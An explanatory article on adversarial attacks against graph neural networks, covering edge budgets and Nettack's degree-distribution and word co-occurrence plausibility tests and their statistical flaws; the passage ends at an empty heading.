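# Unnoticeable and label-preserving changes in adversarial attacks on graphs

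## Graphs, node classifiers and what counts as a small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The idea comes from image recognition, where changes to the pixels too faint for a person to see can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Since 2018 researchers have looked for the same weakness in models that work on graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges, such as people and their friendships, proteins and their interactions, or web pages and their links. They soon found it, but they have not settled which changes to a graph should count. An attack on an image classifier is interesting because the picture still shows the same thing. If an attacker can alter a graph so much that the right answer changes too, a model that changes its answer has not made a mistake.

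The models under attack are mostly graph neural networks (GNNs), which predict from a node's own features combined with those of its neighbours.

### Predicting a paper's topic from its citations

Much of this research uses citation graphs in the form that *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) made standard. Each node is a scientific paper, and an edge joins two papers if either cites the other. A node's features record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper, and its class is the paper's topic. Kipf and Welling's version of Cora, one of these graphs, has 2,708 papers, a vocabulary of 1,433 words and seven topics. The model is given the topics of 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and has to predict the rest. Predicting the classes of individual nodes in a graph where some labels are known is called node classification.

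Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still the usual first target for a new attack. With two layers it computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}\,X\,W^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right)$$

Here $X$ holds one row of features for each paper, and $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the weights that training adjusts. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each paper's row with a weighted sum of that row and the rows of the papers it links to. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second multiplication by $\hat{A}$ brings in information from the neighbours' neighbours, but nothing from further away. Softmax turns the resulting scores into a probability for each topic.

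The weights in the mix depend only on each paper's degree, the number of links it has, written $d_u$ for paper $u$. If $u$ and $v$ are linked, the entry of $\hat{A}$ for the pair is $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$. The entry for a paper's own row is $1/(d_u+1)$, and all other entries are zero. So a paper with two links, to papers that also have two links each, gets an average of three rows with weight 1/3 each. If that paper gains one false link, to a paper that then has three links, the new neighbor gets a weight of 1/4, the same as the paper's own words. For a paper with a hundred links, the same neighbor would supply roughly a hundredth of the mix.

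Mixing helps because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class or have similar features is called homophily. If a paper's abstract is vague but both its neighbours are plainly about neural networks, mixing moves its row towards neural networks, which is probably right. Older methods built this assumption into the training objective by adding a penalty for giving linked nodes different outputs. Kipf and Welling dropped the penalty, because an edge need not mean similarity, and let the network learn from the mixed features instead. Using the graph can improve accuracy considerably. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 0.798 for a two-layer GCN, against 0.559 for an ordinary two-layer network without the graph. An attacker exploits this dependence on the graph, since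 a false edge mixes in the wrong paper's words.

The graphs in these experiments are small and sparse. The figures below come from Kipf and Welling and from the first study of attacks on GNNs, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018). Zügner et al. kept only the largest connected part of each graph. The mean degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes.

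| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Mean degree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (citations) | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.68 | Zügner and colleagues |
| Citeseer (citations) | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.56 | Zügner and colleagues |
| Political blogs (links) | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.36 | Zügner and colleagues |
| Cora (citations) | 2,708 | 5,429 | 4.01 | Kipf and Welling |
| Pubmed (citations) | 19,717 | 44,338 | 4.50 | Kipf and Welling |

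Cora-ML and Cora are different graphs, though some papers use one name for both. Cora-ML has a mean degree of 5.68, but *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a few heavily cited papers raise the mean and most nodes have fewer than three edges. Much of the argument over small changes depends on this fact.

### What an attacker may change, and when

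An attacker can add edges, remove edges, or alter the features of nodes, for instance by inserting a word into a paper's record. Zügner and colleagues call changes to edges structure attacks and changes to features feature attacks. They also distinguish the target, which is the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the nodes that the attacker controls. In a direct attack these are the same node. In an influencer attack the attacker works only through other nodes, which is possible because the GCN uses their features to predict the target's class. Influencer attacks are harder than direct ones. On Cora-ML, Zügner and colleagues found that a GCN classified 90% of their target papers correctly before any attack, 67% after an influencer attack with their method, Nettack, and 1% after a direct one.

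Attacks also differ in timing. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, so it affects the model's input but not its weights. A poisoning attack changes the graph before the model trains on it, so it can also affect the weights. The percentages just given are for poisoning attacks.

In the transductive setting, the test nodes are in the graph during training, but their labels are withheld. Kipf and Welling's model, for example, trained with the topic labels of 140 papers but the words and citations of all 2,708. In the inductive setting, the test nodes join the graph only after training, as a newly published paper would. Zügner and colleagues considered poisoning the natural threat in the transductive setting, because the model trains on the same graph it has to label, including any changes an attacker has made. Many later studies nevertheless combined transductive training with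 evasion attacks. Gosch and colleagues object that the model has then already trained on the clean version of every test node. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), a large re-evaluation of attacks and defences on six graphs including Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, still trains transductively and reports evasion and poisoning side by side.

All the changed graphs that an attacker is allowed to produce make up the perturbation set. Researchers usually define it with an edge budget, the maximum number of edges that the attacker may add or remove. If $A_{uv}$ is 1 when nodes $u$ and $v$ share an edge and 0 when they do not, and $A'$ describes the changed graph, the condition is

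$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

A global budget sets one limit $\Delta$ on changes across the whole graph, wherever they are made. A local budget limits the changes at each node. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) allows for both together, on the grounds that changing many edges at one node "might not be desirable". In an undirected graph, each edge change then counts toward the local budgets of both endpoints. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) divides the budget further, with separate limits for adding edges, deleting edges, adding features and deleting features. When an attack has only one target, a single limit can replace the local budgets. For the results above, Zügner and colleagues allowed as many changes as the target has edges, plus two.

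### Why the image definition does not carry over

For images, researchers define an adversarial example as a small change to the pixels, under some measure of distance, that flips the prediction without altering the picture's content. The definition assumes that a small enough change keeps the label. This is easy to check for images. A typical rule caps how much any one pixel may change, and anyone who doubts that the cap is low enough can compare the two pictures. The assumption can still fail. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Florian Tramèr and others in which people judged that an altered image had changed class while the model's prediction stayed the same.

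One of the two reasons Zügner and colleagues gave for why graphs are harder is that edits to a graph are discrete. A pixel can change by a fraction of a shade, but an edge is either there or not, so the smallest edit is one whole edge. If a paper has a single citation, deleting that edge cuts it off from the graph. One edit can also be enough for the attacker. In the experiments of Ngo and colleagues on Cora, with a budget of exactly one change, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of its targets by evasion and 33.5% by poisoning. The model had classified all the targets correctly on the clean graph. Only ten of every 50 targets were chosen at random. The experimenters picked the other forty for having the lowest degree, the highest degree, the narrowest classification margin or the widest margin, with ten in each group.

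The other reason is that nobody can inspect a large graph by eye. Cora-ML is tiny by commercial standards, yet it has almost four million pairs of papers that an edge could join, and about 0.2% of them have one. A drawing with 7,981 lines looks the same as one with 7,982, and very likely the same as one with several hundred more. This similarity is not evidence that the change was harmless. A person comparing two photographs of a cat can tell at a glance that they look the same and that both show a cat. Nobody can tell by looking at two large graphs whether the change is unnoticeable or whether it preserves the correct labels, so researchers have had to find a substitute for each judgment.

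### Three questions inside "unnoticeable"

Zügner and colleagues introduced the term "unnoticeability", which is still in use. It conflates how many edits the attacker made, whether anyone could detect them, and whether the correct label is still the same, though a change can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Adding one word to the features of a paper on neural networks is the smallest possible change by count and leaves the paper's topic unchanged, but it can still be detectable. When Zügner and colleagues let their attack choose words without restriction, "david" was among the ten words it altered most often in the neural-network papers, although none of them had originally contained it. A first name stands out in a list of technical terms, and they judged such an edit easy to spot, though they report no trial with readers.

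An attacker can also take two edges, one between two neural-network papers and one between two theory papers, and swap their ends so that each neural-network paper links to a theory paper. Every paper keeps the same number of links, so a check on degrees will not detect the swap. Gosch and colleagues use this swap to show that an attacker could repeat it across the whole graph until linked papers mostly differ in topic, without changing any degrees. Each swap takes four edits, two deletions and two additions. A thousand swaps in Cora-ML would take about half as many edits as the graph has edges, which no ordinary budget would permit, yet they would still pass the degree check. A check on whether linked papers share vocabulary might well detect them, so whether a change is detectable depends on who is checking and what they check for.

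The remaining case is awkward for research on attacks. Suppose a paper has a vague abstract and two links, both to neural-network papers. The attacker deletes both and adds two links to theory papers. That makes four edits, the most that the degree-plus-two rule allows, and the paper still has two links. But anyone who saw only the graph and the abstract would now classify the paper as theory. If a GNN does the same, it is hard to say that the attacker has fooled it. It is fair to object that the paper is still about neural networks if some fact outside the graph determines its class, but the classifier has no access to that fact. Gosch and colleagues therefore treat the right answer as the one that the graph and features support, and use a reference classifier as a stand-in for the truth to decide when that answer has changed.

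A large change can also preserve a node's class. Adding a hundred links from a neural-network paper to other neural-network papers would far exceed the budget and be obvious to anyone who looked at that node, but the paper's class would be, if anything, more certain than before.

Researchers have defined an admissible change to a graph in four ways. Zügner and colleagues require the altered graph to keep certain statistics of the original, which they check with tests on node degrees and on which words occur together. The second definition allows only changes that a defender would not detect. The third, which is the most common in practice, limits the number of edges that the attacker may add or remove. The fourth requires the node's true class to stay the same, however many edges the attacker changes.

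## Keeping the degree distribution: the likelihood-ratio test

The oldest of the four definitions requires the attacked graph to keep the original's characteristic statistics. Zügner and colleagues built this requirement into Nettack. For the graph's structure, they chose the degree distribution, which is how many nodes have one link, how many have two, and so on.

Nobody can inspect a graph of thousands of nodes by eye, but anyone can summarise it, and the degree distribution is one of the first summaries an analyst would compute. It has a recognisable shape in many real networks, where many nodes have few links and a few nodes have very many. Two graphs with clearly different degree distributions are easy to tell apart, even if they are otherwise similar. An edge budget alone does not prevent such a difference, because some targets need many edits, and an attacker with a large budget could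 produce a graph that no longer resembles a real network. Zügner and colleagues wanted the attacked graph to look realistic even then, so they also required the attack to preserve the degree distribution.

The rule is also easy to apply because it requires only a list of degrees, not labels, a trained model or a judgment about any node's true class. Research groups can therefore use it with different attacks and get comparable results. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) applied it to attacks that lower a model's accuracy across the whole graph. They argued that anyone would very likely notice a significant change to something as basic as the degree distribution, and they added a rule that no node may lose its last link.

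### How Nettack picks its edits

Nettack looks for the edits that most increase the log-probability of some wrong class relative to the target's original class. For a poisoning attack, an exact search would require retraining a GCN for every possible combination of edits, which is infeasible.

Zügner and colleagues use a simpler stand-in, called a surrogate model. They remove the ReLU step from the two-layer GCN, which lets the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$. The target's scores are then its row of $\hat{A}^2XW$. They train this surrogate once, on the clean graph, and keep $W$ fixed. Nettack then computes what the target's scores would be after each possible single edit, which can add or remove an edge, or add or delete a word in a paper's record. It makes the best edit and repeats the process until it has used up the budget. The experimenters train a real GCN on the altered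 graph only after the attack is finished. The procedure is greedy, so it can miss a pair of edits that work well together but poorly alone.

Before scoring the candidates, Nettack discards any edge change that fails the degree test and any added word that fails a separate test of which words occur together.

### The test, step by step

Bessi (2015) introduced the test in *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions* to decide whether two lists of whole numbers, such as the likes on Facebook posts and on YouTube videos, follow the same power law. Under a power law, the probability of a degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. If the exponent $\alpha$ is 2.5, nodes with 20 links are about 316 times rarer than nodes with two. A larger exponent means fewer highly connected nodes.

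The test first drops every node with a degree below a chosen minimum $d_{\min}$, because real data usually follow a power law only above some minimum, if at all. GreatX, an open-source library that includes the test, sets $d_{\min}$ to 2. The number of remaining nodes is $n$.

The second step estimates the exponent from the remaining degrees:

$$\hat{\alpha} = 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

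The half is there because degrees are whole numbers, while the underlying formula is for continuous quantities. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum of 1. The continuous formula, without the half, gave an estimate of 4.46 for the exponent.

The third step measures how well the fitted power law accounts for the degrees. The measure is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted law assigns to the list. The standard continuous power law, also called the Pareto distribution, gives

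$$l = n\log(\alpha-1) + n(\alpha-1)\log\left(d_{\min}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log d_i$$

with the same lower limit as in the estimate. Nettack needs this number for the degrees of the original graph, for the degrees of the changed graph, and for a pooled list that contains both. Each list gets its own exponent.

The fourth step combines the three:

$$\Lambda = 2\left[l_{\text{original}} + l_{\text{changed}} - l_{\text{pooled}}\right]$$

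Two exponents, one for each list, always fit at least as well as one shared exponent. $\Lambda$ measures how much better they fit. It is zero if the two lists have the same exponent and grows as the exponents move apart.

Finally, the test needs a threshold for $\Lambda$. Bessi states that if both lists are large samples from the same power law, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, because the separate fits estimate two exponents and the pooled fit only one. A statistician would normally conclude that the lists differ if a value so large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, which here means $\Lambda$ above 3.84. Zügner and colleagues set the critical p-value at 0.95 instead of 0.05. This lowers the threshold to about 0.004, roughly a thousandth of the usual one, and $\Lambda$ would exceed it by chance 95% of the time. Nettack may make only edge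 changes that keep $\Lambda$ below this lower threshold.

Zügner and colleagues chose such a high p-value because they were worried about missing real changes. The usual 5% threshold limits false alarms, where the test finds a difference between two lists that came from the same source. Someone checking a graph for tampering would care more about misses, where the attacker has changed the graph and the test finds nothing. Zügner and colleagues could not easily compute the rate of misses, but it generally falls as the false-alarm rate rises, so they accepted a very high false-alarm rate to reduce it. They concluded that if a changed graph passes even a test this strict, the change to its degrees is unnoticeable.

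### Checking every candidate edge

When Nettack attacks a paper in Cora-ML directly, it can add or remove a link to any of the 2,809 other papers, and it has to run this test again on all of these options after each edit because the degrees have changed. Recomputing the statistic from the full list of degrees for every option would take about eight million degree look-ups per edit.

The log-likelihood, however, depends on the degrees through only two numbers, the count $n$ and the sum of the log degrees, which Zügner and colleagues call $R$. An edge change affects the degrees of two nodes. If Nettack adds an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, both already at or above the minimum degree, then $n$ stays the same and

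$$R' = R - \log d_u - \log d_v + \log(d_u+1) + \log(d_v+1)$$

For a removal, $+1$ becomes $-1$. If a node's degree crosses the minimum, the node enters or leaves the list, and $n$ changes by one. The new exponent, the new log-likelihoods and $\Lambda$ follow from $R'$ and $n$, so each check takes the same small number of operations regardless of the graph's size. Nettack always compares the candidate graph with the original rather than with the graph one edit earlier, so the test limits the accumulated change from all edits.

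### How many edges the threshold allows

The threshold of 0.004 is hard to interpret until it is converted into edges. Suppose that both lists contain $n$ degrees, and that $\alpha-1$ for the changed graph is $(1+\varepsilon)$ times its value for the original, so that $\varepsilon$ is the relative difference. With the standard log-likelihood above, most terms cancel and leave

$$\Lambda = 2n\log\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4(1+\varepsilon)}\right) \approx \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

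For $n = 2{,}000$, about the size of Cora-ML, $\Lambda$ reaches 0.004 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.002, so the attacker can change $\alpha-1$ by at most 0.2% in either direction.

With an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum degree of 2, the sum in the estimate of the exponent is $2{,}000/1.5$, or about 1,333. Adding an edge between two papers with three links each increases that sum by $2\log(4/3)$, about 0.575, and lowers $\alpha-1$ by about 0.043%. Four such insertions between separate pairs of papers bring $\Lambda$ to 0.0030, and a fifth brings it to 0.0046, over the limit. At the conventional threshold of 3.84, the attacker could have made 148 insertions.

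Insertions between well-connected papers change the test statistic less, because going from 20 links to 21 hardly changes the logarithm of a paper's number of links. The attacker could make 27 insertions between pairs of papers with 20 links each before exceeding the threshold.

An attacker who removes an edge for each one added keeps $\Lambda$ close to zero. If the added edge joins two papers with three links each and the removed edge joined two papers with four each, the two pairs swap degrees, so the list of degrees is unchanged and $\Lambda$ is exactly zero. If the removed edge instead joined two other papers with three links each, the changes do not fully cancel, but $\Lambda$ is still only about 0.00003, less than 1% of the limit. The threshold therefore restricts the difference between the numbers of additions and removals far more than the total number of edits. The edge swaps described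 earlier do not affect $\Lambda$ because they preserve every node's degree.

A typical attack on one poorly connected paper also stays under the threshold without removing any links. The degree-plus-two rule allows five edits for a paper with three links. If the attacker uses all five to add links to papers with three links each, $\Lambda$ is about 0.0033. The graph passes the test, although anyone comparing the target paper's record before and after would see that it now has eight links instead of three.

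For a target with 20 links, the budget is 22 edits, and adding 22 links to papers with three links each would fail the test. But a paper with only one link is below the minimum degree, so a new link adds it to the bottom of the list, which raises the estimated exponent instead of lowering it. If half of the 22 new links go to papers with one link and half to papers with three, the two effects nearly cancel, and $\Lambda$ is below 0.0001.

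The number of one-sided insertions that the threshold permits grows with the square root of $n$. A graph a hundred times larger allows about ten times as many, so the permitted share of edges shrinks as the graph grows. This limit matters most for the attacks of Zügner and Günnemann, which alter edges all over the graph. In Cora-ML, a budget of 1% of the edges is 79 changes, and if these fall mostly on papers with few links, the attacker has to balance nearly all of them.

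### The printed formula is not the standard one

The log-likelihood that Zügner and colleagues printed in their conference paper, as equation 7, differs from the standard form. In the notation used here it reads

$$l = n\log\alpha + n\alpha\log d_{\min} + (\alpha+1)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log d_i$$

The last term has the wrong sign. A power law makes high degrees improbable, so larger degrees should lower the likelihood. The error goes back to Bessi, who correctly wrote the likelihood as a product with every value in the denominator, but then wrote a plus instead of a minus when taking logarithms.

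The exponent is also inconsistent. Bessi and Zügner et al. both define the power law as $d^{-\alpha}$ and estimate $\alpha$ accordingly, but then insert that estimate into a formula that would be right, apart from the sign, if the probability of a degree fell as $d^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The fitted curve is therefore one power too steep. The estimate also uses $d_{\min}-\frac{1}{2}$ while the likelihood uses $d_{\min}$, which is a smaller mismatch.

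Zügner and colleagues acknowledge the sign error on their project page and say they had corrected it in the preprint and their code by December 2021. Their erratum does not address the exponent. The third-party library DeepRobust, whose version of the test draws partly on the original Nettack code, has the plus sign. GreatX, another third-party library, has two versions of the test, one with a minus and one with a plus. All three functions keep $\alpha+1$.

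These formulas change only the scale of $\Lambda$, which is still zero for identical lists and still grows with the square of $\varepsilon$ for small changes. The table gives the result for an exponent of 2.5, a minimum degree of 2 and $n = 2{,}000$, with the same insertions between papers that have three links.

| Log-likelihood | Approximate $\Lambda$ | Insertions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard form | $0.50\,n\varepsilon^2$ | 4 |
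| Minus sign with $\alpha+1$ (GreatX, first version) | $0.85\,n\varepsilon^2$ | 3 |
| Plus sign with $\alpha+1$ (conference paper, DeepRobust) | $2.07\,n\varepsilon^2$ | 2 |

So in this example the errors make the test stricter, but that depends on the minimum degree. If it were 1, then for exponents between 2 and 3 the plus sign would make $\Lambda$ negative for any small change in the exponent, and every such change would pass. Two studies that both report a threshold of 0.004 may therefore have constrained their attackers differently if they used different software.

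### Two lists that are nearly the same list

The statistical argument for the threshold still fails after the formula is corrected. The chi-squared distribution applies when two samples are drawn independently, as in Bessi's examples, where each sample contains 100,000 numbers. Nettack instead compares a graph with an edited copy of itself. Five edits to one target's links change the degrees of six nodes and leave the rest of the degree list identical.

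Independent samples differ a good deal by chance. Clauset and colleagues give the standard error of the estimated exponent as about $(\alpha-1)/\sqrt{n}$. For 2,000 nodes that is about 2.2% of $\alpha-1$, and two independent estimates would typically differ by about 3.2%. Only one pair in twenty would agree to within 0.2%, and the threshold of 0.004 corresponds to that level of agreement. A graph and its edited copy are not independent samples, so they do not differ by chance. If nobody has edited the graph, $\Lambda$ is always exactly zero, so the false-alarm rate is 0%, not the 95% that Zügner and colleagues had in mind.

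The p-value also doesn't give the rate of misses, which depends on the attacker's edits. An attacker who balances additions and removals can get past any threshold above zero. A defender who had the original list of degrees could compare it with the new one, entry by entry, and find the six nodes. If the graph was also growing normally, the test would be of little use to that defender, because five legitimate new citations between papers with three links each would be enough to make the graph fail.

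A graph that passes the test has an exponent closer to the original's than 95% of independent redraws from the same power law would have. Someone who knows only what kind of network to expect, and has no copy of the original, could not detect the attack from the exponent. This supports part of the original claim, that the attacked graph looks realistic by this one measure, but the test does not give the probability that a defender would miss the attack.

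### Networks that do not follow a power law

The test also assumes that the degrees follow a power law. Zügner and colleagues wrote only that degree distributions often resemble one. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets from various fields that other researchers had conjectured to follow power laws, and ruled out the power law for some of them. They also warn that estimating the exponent does not reveal a poor fit, because the estimate gives the best-fitting power law even if no power law fits well.

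*Scale-free* is the usual term for networks whose degrees follow a power law, and *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) disputes that such networks are common. It also uses likelihood ratios, but to compare the power law with other distributions fitted to the same network's degrees, so it can find that another distribution fits better. Nettack's test assumes a power law under both hypotheses and checks only whether one exponent fits both lists of degrees.

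If the power law holds, $n$ and the sum of the log degrees contain all the information in the data about the exponent. If it does not hold, the test can fail to distinguish very different graphs. For example, every node in one graph might have four links, while in another graph with the same number of nodes, half have two links and half have eight. Since $4 \times 4 = 2 \times 8$, the sums of the logarithms are equal and $\Lambda$ is zero, although a bar chart of the degrees would show the difference. Five edits could not turn one graph into the other, so this hardly matters for an attack on a single paper. It matters more for attacks with large budgets, which were the reason for wanting a constraint beyond the budget.

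The low minimum degree also makes the estimated exponent less accurate. Clauset and colleagues found the estimate accurate to about 1% only when the minimum was around 6 or more. With a minimum of 2, the error could be several times larger than the 0.2% that the threshold permits, though most of it affects both lists alike and cancels when they are compared. Raising the minimum to 6 would improve the estimate, but most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than six links, so the test would ignore them.

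A researcher who doesn't assume that degrees follow a power law can still defend $\Lambda$ as a rough measure of how far the typical degree has moved. They would need another reason to set the limit at 0.004, though, because the chi-squared distribution no longer justifies it.

### Nettack with and without the test

Zügner and colleagues report that when they switched the constraints off, $\Lambda$ rose steadily and the degree distribution moved further from the original as the edits accumulated. The test therefore excludes some edits that Nettack would otherwise make.

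The likelihood-ratio test did not stop the attack. The constrained attack, which could edit both edges and words, needed only about three changes on average to flip a prediction by the surrogate model. The experimenters trained the surrogate on the labels of 10% of the nodes and used another 10% to decide when to stop training. From the remaining nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, they picked 40 targets: the ten classified with the highest confidence, the ten with the lowest, and 20 at random. They repeated this with five random splits of the data.

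The following results are for a GCN trained on the altered graph, with the degree-plus-two budget. The random baseline only adds links from the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. The gradient baseline picks edits by the slope of the model's loss, a method borrowed from attacks on images. In the influencer attack, Nettack can edit only five of the target's neighbours.

| Targets classified correctly by the GCN | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Political blogs |
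|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random links to other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Gradient baseline | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Nettack, influencer | 67% | 62% | 86% |

The edits also worked on models that Nettack had not been designed around. The accuracy of DeepWalk, which ignores the papers' words and learns from random walks along the links, fell from 82% to 2% on Cora-ML. Column Networks, another type of GNN, were less affected, with an accuracy of 17% on Cora-ML and 47% on the political blogs. An attacker who knew only the 10% of Cora-ML nearest to the target could still do considerable damage.

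Zügner and colleagues concluded that their constraints make the changes more realistic and "do not hinder the attack". This is good evidence that GNNs fail on graphs whose degree statistics look normal, but weak evidence that the degree test restrains an attacker. The test on words was applied at the same time, so the results do not isolate the degree test's effect.

The worked example suggests why the test hindered the attacker so little. A paper with three links can receive its entire budget in new links and stay under the threshold, and most papers in Cora-ML have three links or fewer. Among targets with one to five links, the share classified correctly fell from 87.8% to 0.3%. Targets with 100 links or more have budgets of over 100 edits, enough for the threshold to matter, but the GCN still classified only 5% of them correctly after the attack.

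## Keeping features plausible: the co-occurrence test

Nettack can change the words in a paper's record as well as its edges, and the degree test does not cover words. Zügner and colleagues therefore added a second test for whether a new word would look out of place in a particular paper. Attacks that change only edges, such as the later one by Zügner and Günnemann, do not need this test.

### Why word counts are not enough

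Zügner and colleagues thought a direct copy of the degree test would be too limited for features. It would count how many papers contain each word before and after the attack and require the counts to stay close. Suppose 40 papers in a citation graph contain the word "chemical" and none of them is about Bayesian networks. If an attacker adds the word to one abstract on Bayesian networks, the count rises from 40 to 41, which no sensible test on counts would flag. Someone who knew the field might still find the word odd, because it had never appeared alongside the rest of that paper's vocabulary.

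A statistical test on combinations of words would need a model of how probable each combination is in an untouched graph. Cora's 1,433-word vocabulary allows $2^{1433}$ possible combinations, but the dataset has only 2,708 papers to learn from. Words also depend on one another, so multiplying their separate probabilities would give the wrong probability for a combination. Zügner and colleagues considered such a model intractable and chose a deterministic rule that permits or forbids each new word. Unlike the degree test, this rule provides no p-value or error rate.

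### A random walk between words

The rule uses a second graph, called the co-occurrence graph, whose nodes are words instead of papers. An edge joins two words if at least one paper in the original data contains both. Let $c_j$ be the number of other words joined to word $j$.

To decide whether an attacker may add word $i$ to paper $u$, imagine a walker who picks one of the paper's original words at random, then moves at random to one of the words joined to it. The probability of arriving at $i$ is

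$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{c_j}$$

Here $S_u$ is the set of words originally in the paper, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have occurred together and 0 otherwise. The walker takes only one step, so a word that has never occurred with any word in $S_u$ gets a probability of zero.

The probability is highest when the new word has appeared with every word in the paper, which makes every $E_{ij}$ equal to 1. Zügner and colleagues allow a new word if its probability is more than half of that maximum. They give no reason for choosing one half and write that they "simply picked" it.

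Suppose a paper contains two words, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ co-occurs with 4 words and $b$ with 10. The maximum score is $(1/4 + 1/10)/2 = 0.175$, and the cut-off is half of that, 0.0875. A new word that has appeared only with $a$ scores $(1/4)/2 = 0.125$ and passes, while one that has appeared only with $b$ scores $(1/10)/2 = 0.05$ and fails.

The factor $1/|S_u|$ appears in both the probability and the cut-off, so it cancels, and the test becomes a weighted majority vote. Each original word has a weight of $1/c_j$, and those that have appeared with the added word must make up more than half of the total weight.

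Common words therefore count for little in the test. If a paper has one specialised word that co-occurs with 100 others, and ten common words that co-occur with 1,400 each, the specialised word has a weight of 0.01 and the ten common words together have about 0.007. A new word that has appeared only with the specialised word passes, while one that has appeared with all ten common words but never with the specialised one fails. Zügner and colleagues wanted this result because nearly every word has appeared alongside "approach" or "task", so appearing with them is no sign that a word belongs in a given paper.

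The rule never blocks a deletion, since removing a word cannot create a new combination. It compares each new word only with the paper's original words, so Nettack can work out all the permitted additions once, before the attack starts.

### The words Nettack chose

To see what the rule does, Zügner and colleagues ran the attack on Cora-ML with and without their constraints and listed the ten words it altered most often in each of three topics. These words account for about half of all word changes. The table gives three examples from each list. The number after each word is how often it originally occurred in papers on that topic, and the last column gives the average for all ten words.

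| Topic of the attacked papers | Constraints | Examples | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | On | probabilistic (25), bayesian (28), inference (27) | 21.7 |
| Neural networks | Off | david (0), specifications (0), generality (1) | 4.0 |
| Theory | On | approach (56), describes (20), heuristic (4) | 11.5 |
| Theory | Off | designer (0), refines (0), management (0) | 1.2 |
| Probabilistic models | On | task (17), control (16), previously (12) | 7.3 |
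| Probabilistic models | Off | chemical (0), robots (0), corporation (3) | 1.1 |

With the constraints on, the attack clearly used words more typical of the topic, though not in every case. The constrained list for theory papers includes "acquisition", which had occurred in those papers only once, and four words appear in both the constrained and the unconstrained list for the same topic.

Zügner and colleagues concluded that the constrained changes are more subtle. That is reasonable compared with words like "david" and "chemical", but it is their own judgment, and they did not test it with readers. Such a test would also have been odd, because readers would have seen "bayesian" only in a list of words, not in a sentence.

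The words "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference" are plausible in a neural-network paper because some of these papers are about Bayesian methods, but they are also typical of probabilistic models, another topic in the same data. If the attacker adds several of them, the altered record may actually fit that topic better. A rule that favours familiar word combinations doesn't prevent this and may even encourage it.

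Changing edges alone moved the surrogate model's prediction further than changing words alone, but changing both worked best.

### What the rule misses

The rule checks each new word against the paper's original words, but not against the other new words. An attacker can therefore add two words that each pass separately but have never occurred together, which is what the rule was supposed to prevent. The attacker can also use one specialised term to justify adding a word, then delete the term.

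The test is also limited because it considers only pairs of words. Suppose one paper contains "neural" and "protein", another contains "protein" and "theorem", and a third contains "theorem" and "neural". If the attacker adds "theorem" to the first paper, the word gets full support from the other two papers, even if no paper has combined all three words. The test also treats words that have appeared together once the same as words that have appeared together a hundred times.

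How much the rule excludes depends on the vocabulary. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) considered a simpler constraint that bans any pair of words not already found together. With their vocabulary of 500 frequent words, 97.0% of pairs had already occurred together on Cora, 98.2% on CiteSeer and 99.97% on PubMed, so they called the constraint meaningless and dropped it. Nettack's cut-off is more lenient towards any single addition, since a word that has appeared with every word in the paper reaches the maximum and passes. It would have excluded even less on this vocabulary, though it clearly affected the choice of words in Nettack's own experiments.

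In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Nettack's co-occurrence score can identify words that an attacker has altered. They attacked the word features of Cora with two methods and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered feature looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The score's AUROC was 0.52 to 0.63 for an attack called RWCS, depending on how many features the attack changed, and 0.72 to 0.77 for a version of Zügner and Günnemann's attack that edits features.

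Jo and colleagues also trained a neural network on the altered records, without labels showing which entries were false. It reached 0.77 to 0.94 on the first attack and about 0.94 on the second, so the records contained considerable evidence of tampering that the co-occurrence score missed. An attack that obeyed Nettack's rule would presumably be even harder to detect with that score. Passing the rule is therefore weak evidence that a defender would miss the change. Yet the rule was the only plausibility check for altered features that Jo and colleagues knew of in earlier attacks. Most other methods either ignored the problem or capped the total size of the change.

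The rule also works only with features that are either present or absent. Many current systems instead use a language model to turn a text into an embedding, a list of a few hundred or more decimal numbers that represents its meaning. No single number in an embedding stands for a word, so a co-occurrence graph can't be built from them.

### Turning an attack into readable text

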